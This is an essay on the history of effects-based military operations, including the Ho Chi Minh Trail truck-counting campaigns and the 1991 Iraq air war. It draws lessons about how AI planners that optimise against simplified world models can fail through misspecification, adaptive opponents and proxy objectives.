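# What the failure of effects-based operations teaches about optimising against simplified world models

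## Effects-based operations and the models behind them

Effects-based operations (EBO) was a method of military planning that the United States armed forces developed in the 1990s and early 2000s and that several allies later adopted. Planners began with the change the commander wanted in the enemy's condition or behaviour, such as its navy staying in port, and worked backwards through a chain of causes to the actions most likely to produce that change. This required a model of which parts of the enemy's state and society depended on which others, and of how the people in them would react. US Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts and training for all the American services, taught the method until 2008, when its commander withdrew it.

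Many AI systems plan in a comparable way. They have an internal model of how the world responds to actions, and they search it for the actions with the best predicted result. They then act in the real world, where the prediction may be wrong. Officers drew the military models by hand, while AI systems learn theirs from data. Both kinds of planner depend on a simplified model, and both may face an opponent who notices what they are doing.

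### What counted as an effect

Davis (2001) was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US government. In *Effects-Based Operations*, he observed that the term had no agreed definition and offered one. He called operations effects-based when planners treat the enemy as a system and consider the full range of direct, indirect and cascading effects that military, diplomatic, psychological and economic instruments may achieve, with varying probability.

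The US *Joint Forces Command Glossary* defines a direct effect as the immediate result of an action, with no mechanism in between, such as a bridge falling when a bomb hits it. An indirect effect occurs through an intermediate step, often after a delay, and may be hard to recognise. Cascading effects are indirect effects that spread through one enemy system and into others, usually from higher levels of war to lower ones, as when the loss of a central headquarters disrupts many units on the battlefield.

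Davis added the emphasis on probability himself, hoping it would give enthusiasts and sceptics some common ground. He wanted analysts to report the most likely, best and worst outcomes, because he thought a single best estimate could badly mislead a commander. He also separated physical effects, such as wrecking equipment, disrupting a process or killing soldiers, from behavioural ones, such as demoralising troops, confusing a commander or persuading a leader to give in.

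The idea began in the Air Force. According to Davis, its advocates included officers who, as young men, had seen airpower used ineffectively in Vietnam and were determined to do better. *How to Win and Know It* (Sullivan, 2007) credits much of the theory to Colonel John Warden, who pictured an enemy state as five concentric rings. Joint Forces Command adopted the concept around 2000 and broadened it from choosing bombing targets to combining force with diplomacy, information and economic pressure.

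Davis rejected the contrast that advocates often drew between EBO and attrition, the wearing down of enemy forces by destroying them. Destruction is one way to change an enemy's behaviour, and he pointed out that beaten armies and lost territory contributed a great deal to the shock of the German victory over France in 1940. He saw EBO as giving planners more to consider while keeping the older methods.

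### The planning sequence

US Joint Forces Command's pamphlet *Doctrinal Implications of Operational Net Assessment (ONA)* (2004) explains the command's approach to officers using an invented enemy, Red, and an invented waterway, the Straits of Hondo. The planner starts with an objective, phrased as a task for the friendly side, to keep the straits open to shipping and friendly access. The planner then rewrites the objective as a desired effect, phrased as Red's conduct, that Red does not prevent shipping and friendly access through the straits. This rewording commits the planner to a theory of what governs Red's conduct. If the effect seems too broad, planners split it into narrower ones: Red does not attack ships by air, does not attack them by sea, and does not mine the straits.

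Analysts then search for nodes, which are people, places or physical things in the enemy's system. A link is a relationship between two nodes, such as dependence. A node that bears on a desired effect is called a key node. For the mining effect, the key nodes include the ports and airfields from which Red could lay mines and the leaders of Red and of neutral countries. The staff assigns an action to each key node and resources to each action. For example, aircraft can strike a port, and diplomats can press Red's leader, who already has reason to hesitate because mines would also hurt Red's trade. The staff also records the secondary and unintended effects it expects from each action.

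Assessment is the last step in the sequence, and US Joint Forces Command thought it was possibly the hardest. The command's planners used two kinds of measure. A measure of performance records whether units hit their targets and how much damage they did. A measure of effectiveness, which the command conceded was most often subjective, indicates whether the desired effect has occurred. The Hondo example shows how much the two can differ. If the strait is unmined, Red may have decided against mining it, lost the means to do so, or not yet made up its mind. The right next move is different in each case, and the commander cannot tell from a count of mines which case he is in.

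According to Sullivan, in 2005 the command stopped presenting EBO as the way to conduct operations and began to describe an effects-based approach as one way among others. Its 2006 handbook placed effects between objectives and the tasks units carry out, and called for staff to repeat the cycle of tasking and assessment throughout an operation.

### From a power station to a decision

Suppose planners add a power station to the Hondo plan as a target. They want Red's coastal commander to keep his minelayers in port, and they reason that he will if they strike the station that supplies his headquarters. The causal chain and probabilities in this example are invented.

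| Link in the chain | What the planner has to know | Kind of link | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles hit the transformers, so the station stops supplying power | Weapon accuracy, the plant's layout | Engineering | 0.95 |
| The station stops, so the headquarters loses mains power | The grid's wiring and spare lines | Engineering | 0.95 |
| Mains power fails, so radar and radio go down | Generators, fuel stocks, repair crews | Mostly engineering | 0.80 |
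| Radar and radio go down, so the commander loses track of the opposing fleet | His other sources, such as couriers and fishing boats | Part engineering, part human ingenuity | 0.90 |
| He loses track of the fleet, so he concludes that his minelayers would not survive | How he reasons when he knows little | Psychology | 0.50 |
| He reaches that conclusion, so he keeps them in port | His orders, his courage, his fear of superiors | Psychology | 0.60 |

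Each figure is the chance that a link holds if all the earlier ones have held, so the planner multiplies them. The first four links all hold about 65 per cent of the time, and all six hold about 19 per cent of the time. A planner who feels confident about the commander's reactions and gives each of the last two links 0.9 gets 53 per cent for all six. The planner cannot use wiring diagrams or range tests to find out which estimate is nearer the truth.

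The psychological links can also produce the opposite of the intended effect. A commander who has lost sight of the fleet and contact with his capital may conclude that the war has begun and lay his mines at once. In its account of an Air Force document on effects-based planning, Air & Space Forces Magazine used the example of bombing a bridge, which might slow an enemy force but also enrage the people who live nearby.

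Davis reports that in the Kosovo war of 1999, nearly all of NATO's leaders expected the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to give in as soon as the bombing started. He held out. By the time he conceded, the air campaign was growing more effective, ground forces were preparing to invade, his position at home was weakening, and he may have been exhausted. Davis doubted that anyone would ever establish exactly why he gave in. Such a success does little to improve the model, because the planner cannot tell which causal link produced it.

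Some supporters of the method accepted this. Edward Smith defined EBO as shaping the behaviour of friends, enemies and neutrals in a 2002 book published by the CCRP, the Defense Department's research programme on command and control. But he wrote that human thinking involves too many variables for anyone to trace reliably how a specific action leads to a specific reaction, and he advised planners to think in broad kinds of effect, such as shock or chaos. Jobbágy (2009), a critic of EBO, began from much the same observation in *From Effects-Based Operations to Effects-Based Force*, arguing that cause and effect are easy to connect only when they are close together, because the number of other factors grows with the distance between them. He went further than Smith, concluding that armies should put learning and adaptation ahead of planning for desired effects. The two writers disagreed less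 about whether long causal chains are predictable than about whether a coarse forecast is still a good enough basis for a plan.

### A whole country as a database

Joint Forces Command wanted a shared database and analysis of the enemy, the surroundings and the American side, which it called operational net assessment (ONA). Analysts filled it using system-of-systems analysis (SoSA). They divided the enemy into six systems (political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information) and traced the dependencies within and between them, looking for the nodes through which outside pressure would have the most influence. A single port might appear in several systems, as a naval base, a source of customs revenue and the main employer of a city.

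Analysts were supposed to start work before any crisis. A regional commander would name a country or contingency, and analysts would store entries linking effects to nodes, nodes to actions, and actions to resources. If a crisis came, planners would update the entries and use them to assemble courses of action. US Joint Forces Command estimated that one stand-alone database might take up to a year to build. It also acknowledged that full use of ONA required the cooperation of civilian agencies, a network of outside experts and better tools for understanding cause and effect, and that these were unlikely to be available soon.

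The command did consider the enemy's reactions. Its pamphlet describes the adversary as a complex, adaptive system, and the process included an analysis of how Red saw the United States. But each entry in the resulting product recorded effects, nodes, actions, resources, consequences and the reasons for linking them, so it could include Red's reply only as a consequence that an analyst had already thought of. Updating helped to the extent that the staff could detect a change and revise the entries before Red changed again.

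### Closed and open systems

How much to trust such a model depends on the system it describes. Davis calls a target system closed if it cannot effectively draw on outside resources to change, and open if it can. A power grid is closed in the short run, because large replacement transformers take months to arrive. A guerrilla movement with a foreign sponsor is open. Davis also distinguishes programmed adaptation, in which a system switches to an alternative it already has, from creative adaptation, in which it does something beyond its existing alternatives.

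Both programmed and creative adaptation can occur in closed and open systems. A grid that reroutes current automatically is closed, and its adaptation is programmed. A besieged garrison is also closed, but its engineers may adapt creatively by running a radio from truck batteries. An army that replaces lost tanks under a standing contract with an ally is open, and its adaptation is programmed. The guerrillas with a sponsor are also open, but they adapt creatively. An enemy in a closed system therefore has limited resources but can still improvise. Whether a system is closed also depends on the time frame, since a railway that cannot import new bridges this week may well do so within a year.

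Mattis made roughly this distinction in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, the 2008 document that withdrew the doctrine. He accepted that effects-based thinking had improved targeting against well-defined closed systems such as power grids, road networks and railways, but denied that it could anticipate how leaders or societies would react. In the power-station chain, that limit falls somewhere around the third or fourth link, where repair crews and couriers start to matter.

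### The vocabulary of AI planning

AI researchers use the term "world model" for a planner's representation of how the environment responds to actions. A military staff's world model is a set of diagrams and a database, while a machine's is often a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's predictions fit recorded experience. The model gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability that situation s turns into situation s′ when the planner takes action a. Every row of the power-station table is an estimate of this sort.

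The objective is the quantity that the planner tries to maximise. Engineers commonly write it as a sum of rewards, which are numbers the planner receives at each step. In the Hondo plan, the sum might be the number of days without mines. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "if the generators restart, strike the fuel depot", whereas a fixed plan sets the actions in advance, like a timetable. The planning horizon is the number of steps of consequence that the planner relies on its model to predict, which is six in the power-station chain.

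A machine that plans with these parts uses its world model to predict the total reward up to the horizon for each policy it considers, then adopts the policy with the highest total. Nothing in the calculation guarantees that the real environment will produce the predicted total. Errors also accumulate as the model predicts further ahead. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of being right at each step, and its errors are independent, it gets an entire ten-step chain right only about 60 per cent of the time. A shorter horizon reduces that risk but hides delayed consequences from the planner.

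The comparison with a military staff is limited because a machine may learn from millions of recorded steps, many of them nearly alike. A staff may never have seen anyone bomb this grid, and it has certainly not watched this commander respond to the same strike a thousand times.

### Three ways for a plan to fail

The model may be wrong, perhaps because the analysts missed a second power line to the headquarters. Some errors are in a single number, such as the size of a fuel stock, and better intelligence corrects them. Other errors are in the model's structure. A diagram of cables and transformers has no parameter for a commander's fear of his superiors, so no parameter values can make it match the real environment. Researchers call this model misspecification. Searching through many candidate plans can make matters worse, because the top-scoring plan may score well only because of a mistake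 in the model, a failure known as model exploitation.

The opponent may change after the staff has finished an accurate model. The first strike works as predicted, but Red then moves the headquarters into a bunker with its own generators, or lets local captains lay mines without orders. This could also be called a modelling error, since a perfect model would have included Red's responses, but it is useful to treat it separately because more data may not correct it. More observations of the grid will reveal a missing power line, whereas more observations of Red's old habits may only make the planner more confident about behaviour that Red has abandoned.

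The objective may omit something the planner cares about. In this case, the prediction holds, Red does not adapt, the strait stays clear, and every measure of effectiveness shows success, but the same station also supplied a hospital. US Joint Forces Command listed such harm among collateral effects, giving the example of an attack on a communications facility that cuts power to a local hospital. It noted that this harm could determine whether to attack at all, but that can happen only if someone gives the harm weight. "Days without mines" is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the planner pursues in place of what it cares about, and it contains no term for patients. With a better world model, the planner would forecast the hospital blackout more accurately but still choose the strike, because the blackout would not affect the objective.

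## Counting trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, 1967–1973

In the Hondo example, the measure of success was days without mines. The United States had already judged a long campaign by a similar measure, the number of trucks its aircraft destroyed in southern Laos. The trucks carried supplies from North Vietnam to communist forces in South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads, footpaths and rivers. A system of sensors and computers called Igloo White located the trucks for the bombers. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, in *Igloo White*, dates the system's start to late 1967, decades before anyone used the term effects-based operations. But its planners reasoned in the same way, working backwards from the goal of a weaker enemy in the south to something that aircraft could hit.

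### From a sound in the jungle to a bomb

By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had concluded that bombing North Vietnam was having little effect on the war in the South. A panel of scientists called the Jason Summer Study developed an alternative, a barrier of sensors and mines across the trail, according to *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history (Nalty 2005). The panel estimated that the barrier would cost about $800 million, not counting aircraft. It warned that the enemy might trick the sensors, sweep the mines, bring in anti-aircraft guns and open new routes, so the Americans would have to keep changing their weapons and tactics.

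Aircraft dropped two main kinds of sensor, about 20,000 in all according to Correll's *Igloo White*. Acoustic sensors hung in the trees by their parachutes and picked up engine noise, while seismic sensors stuck in the ground and picked up vibrations. An aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand, where a unit called Task Force Alpha analysed them with IBM computers.

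In a technique called Commando Bolt, the sensors stood in strings along a road, about 660 feet apart. A convoy that set off a new sensor every 30 seconds was moving at 15 miles an hour and would reach an aiming point two miles ahead in eight minutes. An intelligence officer at a console read off the convoy's speed, size and direction, and the computer worked out when it would arrive. A controller then radioed the place and time to jets, which used a radio navigation system to drop their bombs there, usually at night. In other attacks, Task Force Alpha passed its information to an airborne command post, which sent a gunship or a spotter plane to look for the trucks.

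The system's world model was fairly good at representing truck movements. A general who inspected Nakhon Phanom during the 1970–71 dry season found that the system was tracking vehicles with a delay of less than five minutes. It only had to predict a short way ahead, and a truck on a jungle road has few possible routes.

The United States spent about $1.68 billion on sensors, computers and other surveillance equipment, and another $450 million on laser-guided bombs and aircraft modifications. By Nalty's account, running the system cost about $200 million a year. Melvin Laird, a later Secretary of Defense, put the cost of attacking the trail as a whole at $1.5 billion a year.

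### Turning trucks into tons

From November 1968 to the spring of 1972, the Air Force ran seven campaigns called Commando Hunt. The odd-numbered ones took place in the dry seasons, when the roads carried most of the traffic. The causal model behind the campaigns was that fewer trucks would mean fewer supplies reaching the South, fewer supplies would weaken the enemy there, and a weakened enemy could not mount a major offensive while American troops went home.

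Officials disagreed from the start about whether bombing could cut supplies enough to affect the war in the South. In August 1967, McNamara told a Senate subcommittee that bombing the North could not stop Hanoi from delivering enough to sustain the war there. His senior officers testified that closing the port of Haiphong and cutting the railway to China would appreciably reduce what got through. In a policy review in early 1969, sceptical agencies estimated that 10 to 15 truckloads a day would be enough to sustain the communist forces.

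Nobody could watch the supplies arrive, so the Seventh Air Force, the headquarters in charge of the campaign, estimated them from trucks and explosions. In the first campaign, its analysts counted 2.09 tons of supplies lost for each truck destroyed and 0.52 tons for each truck damaged. They added an allowance for every fire and every secondary explosion, which is an explosion that a bomb sets off in whatever it hits. By the third campaign, they counted one ton per truck, and only for trucks heading south. They counted 750 pounds for each secondary explosion until 24 March 1970 and 1,000 pounds after that.

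For the third campaign, the analysts estimated that 66,196 tons had entered the trail. They then subtracted the 31,954 tons they estimated air attack had destroyed and the 15,266 tons they estimated the people running the trail had used, which left 18,976 tons for the forces in South Vietnam. Overcounting the damage therefore lowered the estimate of what the enemy received. If the bombing had destroyed half as much as the analysts thought, the enemy would have received nearly twice their estimate.

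The figures in this table come from Nalty, except the last row's truck count, which is his total of 46,000 for the four dry seasons minus the counts in the other rows.

| Dry season | Trucks claimed | Share of cargo estimated to reach the South |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 4,356 destroyed, 1,653 damaged | 18 per cent |
| 1969–70 | 6,428 destroyed, 3,604 damaged | 28.6 per cent |
| 1970–71 | 20,926 destroyed or damaged, later cut by about 1,500 | 11.7 per cent |
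| 1971–72 | Roughly 10,500 destroyed or damaged | No figure given |

Some commanders saw the danger of such a proxy objective. General David Jones, who had been vice commander of the Seventh Air Force, pointed out that the campaign could have succeeded without destroying a single truck, since its purpose was to keep supplies out of South Vietnam. General George Brown, who commanded the Seventh Air Force until 1970, also warned against judging progress by truck kills, but the headquarters continued to do so.

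### More trucks than there were

In 1968, Task Force Alpha estimated that no more than 872 trucks were working in southern Laos during the rainy season. By the spring of 1971, its estimate was about 3,375. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged six times that number in the dry season that had just ended. Replacements could explain only part of the gap, because North Vietnam had imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. Crews may have damaged the same truck more than once, but they claimed to have destroyed nearly 10,000. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, later said that the claims had at times been for twice as many trucks as the enemy had.

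For a while, analysts kept a running balance of trucks imported minus trucks destroyed. They lost interest in it in late 1968, when they realised that factories in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe could produce an estimated 50,000 trucks a month. After that, they tended to compare kills with sightings, although they still had detailed import figures. The production estimate was a good reason to stop expecting North Vietnam to run out of trucks, but the balance would also have shown analysts that they were overcounting kills.

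Historians in Project CHECO, an Air Force study programme, applied this kind of check to an ally's claim during the war. When South Vietnamese troops raided the trail in early 1971, their general staff reported destroying more than 170,000 tons of ammunition. The historians rejected the figure because only about 160,000 tons of supplies of every kind had entered Laos in three dry-season campaigns. American headquarters put the loss at roughly 20,000 tons.

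Most of the truck claims came from crews who had seen a flash or a fire in the dark. During the 1970–71 season, AC-130 gunship crews tried to videotape their attacks, and photo interpreters could confirm no more than half of the reported hits. Fires often blinded the cameras, so some unconfirmed hits may have been real, but even a confirmed hit did not always destroy the truck. AC-130s accounted for 12,741 of that season's claims. When the Air Force tightened its criteria, the season's total fell by only about 7 per cent.

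Commando Bolt's results were even harder to check. The Seventh Air Force credited Commando Bolt jets with destroying or damaging 888 trucks in 1,848 attacks in 1969–70. General Alton Slay, who later ran Seventh Air Force operations, doubted that anyone could prove they had destroyed even one. The following season, Project CHECO recorded 338 trucks destroyed in one group of 2,586 strikes on moving trucks. Analysts thought these reports were conservative, but they had no other measure.

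The claimed efficiency also rose fast. The CIA calculated that from January to October 1967, American aircraft flew 24 sorties for every truck they destroyed or damaged in Laos. In November the figure fell to six, an improvement the agency could not fully explain. By 1969–70, AC-130 crews were claiming more than five trucks per sortie. The AC-130s carried night-vision and infrared equipment that the earlier aircraft lacked, so some of this improvement was probably real.

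The CIA thought the only sound test of the bombing was what enemy forces were doing in South Vietnam, and that if they could still fight when they chose, the bombing was at most an inconvenience. The CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970) judged that operations in that year's wet season had destroyed only a small quantity of supplies. The same year, an interagency panel in Washington noted that the Seventh Air Force had initially underestimated the cargo entering the trail by 38 per cent, and questioned whether an estimating system that needed such large corrections was valid.

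The agency, however, seriously misjudged the flow of arms through Cambodia, while the American military command in Saigon judged it more accurately. *Analytic Tug-of-War* (Mobley, 2025) examines why. After a coup in Cambodia in 1970, Cambodian officers handed over shipping records showing that about 29,000 tons of cargo for communist forces had passed through the port of Sihanoukville between December 1966 and April 1969, none of which could have been stopped by bombing trucks in Laos.

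### How the trail changed

The North Vietnamese moved most of their trucks at night and hid the roads under trellises of vines and cut branches. They built dummy truck parks with vehicles of wood or canvas. They also put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks, so that when an aircraft opened fire, the burning fuel blinded its infrared sensors and made the wreck look like a new kill. This deception was especially useful because it wasted the Americans' bombs and also inflated their count of destroyed trucks, which they used to measure success.

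There is less evidence that the North Vietnamese fooled the ground sensors. Dinh Duc Thieu, a North Vietnamese logistics general, said his side could recognise an aircraft dropping sensors because it dived at a shallower angle and the objects fell more slowly. His troops could then search the area and destroy the sensors or avoid them. Nalty adds that the troops could also deceive the sensors, "perhaps" by playing recordings of truck noise, but this describes a possibility rather than a recorded incident. Some false signals arose without enemy deception. Task Force Alpha's chief of targeting recalled that voices on a sensor recording might be radio interference from an airfield in Thailand or the Saigon police.

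The North Vietnamese did more to undermine the American system by building roads than by deceiving it. In 1968, American intelligence estimated that 19,450 engineers and labourers were repairing and extending the trail. Thieu put the network at about 4,000 miles of roads, rivers and paths by the early 1970s, and later estimates went as high as 12,000. When aircraft cut a road and scattered mines around the crater, repair crews cleared the way or built a bypass. Colonel William Skliar, who had run the Seventh Air Force's control centre, complained that the Americans bombed the same chokepoints every dry season, so the enemy knew where to send repair crews and guns.

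The North Vietnamese also avoided the sensors by sending supplies down rivers. Engineers built small dams to deepen the channels, then floated fuel drums and waterproof bags downstream, with no engine noise for a sensor to detect. In the summer of 1970, pilots reported destroying 54 of the 140 dams on one stretch of river, but the North Vietnamese had repaired all of them by November. They also floated logs wrapped in chains ahead of the cargo to counter magnetic mines.

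In the 1971–72 season, the North Vietnamese also timed convoys for the gap between the Americans' day and night flights. Daytime aircraft tended to return to base in the late afternoon, when the ground crews changed shifts, while the gunships waited for darkness to protect them. The North Vietnamese also added anti-aircraft guns faster than the bombers could destroy them. The Seventh Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 750 guns in 1969–70, yet its own estimate of the number in action rose by about 150 over the season.

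The Americans also adapted, sometimes successfully. Gunners had been listening to Commando Bolt's radio traffic and working out its code words. After the Air Force introduced scrambled voice radio in January 1970, the threat from ground fire dropped so sharply that Navy and Marine jets stopped flying with escorts the next month. But Task Force Alpha could still plant sensors usefully only along routes it already knew about.

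### Did the bombing matter?

The bombing's defenders had evidence for their view. Jones believed that shortages of food and ammunition, many caused by air attack, had kept the communists from repeating the 1968 Tet offensive, a wave of assaults on South Vietnam's cities, in 1969. A communist officer who served south of Da Nang in 1969 remembered having nothing to eat. But the communists had also lost many men and supplies in the Tet offensive, and allied troops were finding their hidden stores in the South. Momyer pointed to the spring of 1971, when the communists launched no large attack even though American troops were leaving and South Vietnam was vulnerable. Hanoi may have been waiting for more American troops to leave, however.

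The campaign tied down people, and one Pentagon official cited an estimate that more than 75,000 men, women and children were working to get supplies through. But the 1970 interagency panel thought the trail needed no more than 10 per cent of North Vietnam's armed forces. The supply system was also thoroughly open, in Davis's terms, since North Vietnam's allies paid for the trucks. The same official predicted that the 1971–72 campaign would destroy trucks equal to only about 1 per cent of a year's production in China and the Soviet Union.

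Even sympathetic analysts thought the bombing had less effect than the wartime figures indicated. General George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968–69, later estimated that air power had impeded perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's logistics. Thomas Thayer, who had led analysis of the war for the Pentagon, thought that the bombing probably limited how much fighting the North could support, but that the limit was high. He suggested that more than two-thirds of the cargo that started down the trail reached the battlefield. The Seventh Air Force had estimated less than 30 per cent for the first, third and fifth campaigns.

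On 30 March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked how his analysts had missed so much equipment and so many supplies. One of them, C. V. Sturdevant, replied that the estimates had been wrong because sensors covered only the known roads, and much of the material had probably travelled at least part of the way on undiscovered roads. The analysts had modelled the trail as if it consisted only of the monitored roads.

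The bombing may have had some effect even though the invasion went ahead. Some of the attackers crossed the border between North and South Vietnam directly, without using the trail. Colonel Herman Gilster, a former Seventh Air Force analyst, argued that less cargo had been getting through since 1970, and that Hanoi might even have attacked because its stocks in the South were running down. His argument is hard to reconcile with a year in which North Vietnam's total imports had nearly tripled, though goods arriving at Haiphong still had to reach the South. At the least, the campaign failed to prevent the offensive it was meant to prevent.

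Gilster's more persuasive point was that Hanoi had controlled the pace of the war. When supplies ran short, its troops could avoid battle until more arrived, so even a large loss on the trail need not lead to defeat. During the invasion, however, North Vietnamese divisions used up men and ammunition in continuous fighting, while the United States mined North Vietnam's ports and cut its railway to China. Nalty concludes that bombing supply lines did far more damage then than it had done in Laos, because the enemy could no longer stop fighting while it replaced its losses.

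## The air campaign against Iraq, 1991

Unlike North Vietnam, whose allies kept replacing the trucks it lost, Iraq had no such backers when it fought the United States in 1991. After Iraq invaded Kuwait the previous August, even the Soviet Union sided with the American-led coalition to expel it. The coalition bombed Iraq and its forces in Kuwait for 43 days from 17 January, and a ground offensive in the last four days ended the war. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces EBO in considerable part to this campaign, whose principal attack planner was David Deptula, an Air Force lieutenant colonel.

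### Five rings

Deptula built on the ideas of John Warden, who ran a Pentagon planning cell called Checkmate. Warden thought of an enemy as a system that depends on a few centres of gravity, and he wanted to strike those first. *Out of the Web and Into the Revolution* (Riggins, 1995) lists Warden's five rings, from the centre outwards, as leadership, organic essentials (what a state needs to keep running, such as electricity and oil), infrastructure, population and fielded military forces. Warden told Gautam, in *Interview with John Warden*, that he first developed the rings to explain what air power did for a nation and how it differed from other kinds of force. They later became a targeting tool.

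In August 1990, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander for the region, asked the Air Force for an air option against Iraq. Warden's cell produced a plan called Instant Thunder, and Schwarzkopf embraced it on 17 August. General Charles Horner, who commanded the air forces in the region, thought it did too little to stop a further Iraqi advance, but he kept some of the Washington planners in Riyadh to work on the offensive under Brigadier General Buster Glosson. Their group was so secret that it became known as the Black Hole.

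The planners used the rings to derive eight categories of target. The first ring, leadership, covered government buildings, command bunkers and the communications linking them to the army and the public. The second held electricity, oil, military factories and stores, and the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. The third held railways and bridges. The planners put Scud ballistic missiles in the outermost ring, with the armed forces. They assigned no targets to the population ring, because President George Bush and his advisers had ruled out attacks on the Iraqi people or their food supply. The planners could therefore influence civilians' attitudes only through propaganda and the bombing of other targets.

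### Attacking in parallel

*Effects-Based Operations: Change in the Nature of Warfare* (Deptula, 2001) compares two ways of fighting to two ways of wiring Christmas lights. In a series circuit, the current reaches each bulb only through the one before it, whereas in a parallel circuit it reaches them all at once. Earlier air forces had fought in series, knocking out radars, control centres, airfields and missile sites before they could reach the targets they valued most. In the Second World War, the Allied campaign against German ball-bearing and aircraft factories took seven months, the one against transport took five and the one against oil took six. While the Allies concentrated on one industry, the others had time to recover.

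The plan for the first 24 hours against Iraq listed 152 targets, not counting army units and missile sites. That was more than the US Eighth Air Force had hit in all of 1942 and 1943. Deptula argued that the coalition struck vital systems faster than Iraq could repair them, adapt or find alternatives. Speed was his main answer to the problem of adaptation, because a planner has less need to predict the enemy's reply if the enemy has no time to make one.

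Laser-guided bombs and the F-117, a stealth aircraft that was hard to detect on radar, made this pace possible. In one early attack near Basra, 41 conventional aircraft flew against three aiming points. Eight bombed those points, and the rest jammed radars, attacked missile sites or watched for enemy fighters. At the same time, 20 F-117s flew against 37 aiming points in other areas that were at least as dangerous.

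Deptula's other idea was to control the enemy's systems instead of destroying them. He illustrated it with the sector operations centres that directed Iraq's air defences. Intelligence officers at first identified two of these, each with two underground bunkers, and weapons experts calculated that destroying either centre would take eight F-117s. The planners had only 16, so the two centres would have used up the whole force. Then the intelligence officers found four centres, each with three to five smaller subordinate interceptor centres, which had radar posts below them in turn.

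One planner asked his colleagues to imagine a 2,000-pound bomb exploding at the other end of their building. They might survive, but they would leave. If Iraqi controllers also left, their centre would stop working long enough for the coalition's more vulnerable aircraft to get past. By 6 September, the planners had rewritten the attack so that no centre received more than two F-117 loads. On the first day of the war, F-117s flew 42 sorties and made 76 target attacks, whereas the original plan had assigned 16 aircraft to two targets.

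The new plan relied on a fairly easy forecast of human behaviour. Most people will leave a building after a bomb hits it, and the planners needed them to stay away only briefly. Destroying the bunkers may not have been a realistic alternative anyway. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) concluded that a single bomb, even one designed to penetrate hardened structures, could not break into them.

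The same way of thinking changed how Deptula's group judged success. On 15 February, the group received an intelligence report that the attack on electricity had not met its objective, because the bombers had not damaged every plant on the list to a set percentage. But Baghdad had no power, and the rest of the country had little. Some Iraqi managers had shut down their own plants, hoping the bombers would spare them. The count of damaged plants made a successful attack look like a failure, the opposite of the error in Laos, where counts of destroyed trucks had made a doubtful campaign look successful.

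### Planned and actual effects

The survey's analysts compared the planners' goals with what the bombing achieved, although they had no access to Iraqi records. Davis condensed their findings into a scorecard. The table gives his results for targets on land and in the air.

| Target | Planned effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences and airfields | Win control of the air early; contain or destroy the air force | The defence network collapsed, though low-altitude guns and missiles remained; Iraqi aircraft did not engage and eventually fled to Iran |
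| Leadership and communications | Disrupt the government; isolate Saddam Hussein from his people and his troops in Kuwait | Unknown disruption; Saddam survived; communications much reduced but not cut |
| Electricity | Shut down the national grid with little lasting damage | Rapid shutdown; some unintended damage |
| Oil | Cut the flow of fuel to the army with no lasting damage | Refining fell by 94 per cent; 20 per cent of fuel and lubricants destroyed |
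| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; Scuds | Destroy weapons and production; set back the nuclear programme for the long term; prevent use | Some chemical weapons destroyed and none used; nuclear programme merely "inconvenienced"; missile launches somewhat suppressed |
| Railways and bridges | Cut supply lines to Kuwait | Bridges destroyed, but the Iraqis found ways around them |
| Republican Guard and other ground forces | Destroy the Guard, Iraq's best troops; halve the army's effectiveness before the ground offensive | Much less effect on the Guard than intended; front-line units lost half their strength or much of their morale |

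Electricity was the clearest success. Iraq had about 25 major power plants, which it could neither hide nor move, and few spare parts for them. The coalition shut down most of the system within a night or two and used only about 280 strikes on electricity during the whole war. But the planners also wanted Iraq to recover quickly after the war, so they intended crews to hit transformers and control buildings and spare the generators. Crews often hit the generator halls anyway because they were the most obvious targets. Glosson's clearest written guidance on this did not reach every unit until early February.

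The attack on oil also had the predicted physical effect. Three refineries held 90 per cent of Iraq's refining capacity, so a few hits on their distillation towers disabled much of it. It is less clear that this hurt the army. Iraqi troops in Kuwait were dug in and burning little fuel, they had stocks nearby, and Kuwait had many oilfields of its own. The loss of the refineries would have mattered more in a longer war with more movement.

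Communications were harder to disable than the planners expected. Iraq could send messages by coaxial cable, microwave relay or fibre-optic line, and used computers to switch between them. After two weeks of attacks on the main exchanges, the national network was still working. The planners moved on to smaller and smaller parts of it, including cables under bridges in Baghdad, and their list of communications targets grew from 56 to nearly 150. On 25 February, Saddam could apparently still order a general withdrawal from Kuwait.

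### Forecasting what people would do

Some planners also hoped that blackouts would turn Iraqis against Saddam. Warden's staff argued over this before the war. Those who had travelled in the region doubted that losing electricity would do much to morale in a country where farmers still ploughed by hand. Others thought that oil money had made city dwellers dependent on electricity. Glosson independently reached the same conclusion after talking to officers from Arab countries in the coalition.

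After the war, Kurds in the north and Shiite Muslims in the south rebelled, and Saddam's forces put them down. The rebellions followed a crushing defeat on the ground as well as the bombing, so they are weak evidence of what the blackout did by itself. The U.S. Air Force analysts thought the bombing had shaken the regime, but that the blackout may have been less effective than the planners hoped at getting people in central Iraq to risk a revolt. They could not estimate how close the attacks on leadership had come to paralysing the government.

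The most damaging surprise was the coalition's own reaction to one of its strikes. On 13 February, two F-117s each dropped a bomb on the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which intelligence officers believed had become an active command post. Families were spending the night on its upper level. Iraqi sources put the dead at 200 to 300 civilians, more than 100 of them children, and television showed the pictures worldwide. Schwarzkopf began to review every proposed target in central Baghdad himself, and strikes on leadership fell sharply for the next week. The five rings described only the enemy, so a planner who worked only from them could not have accounted for this reaction.

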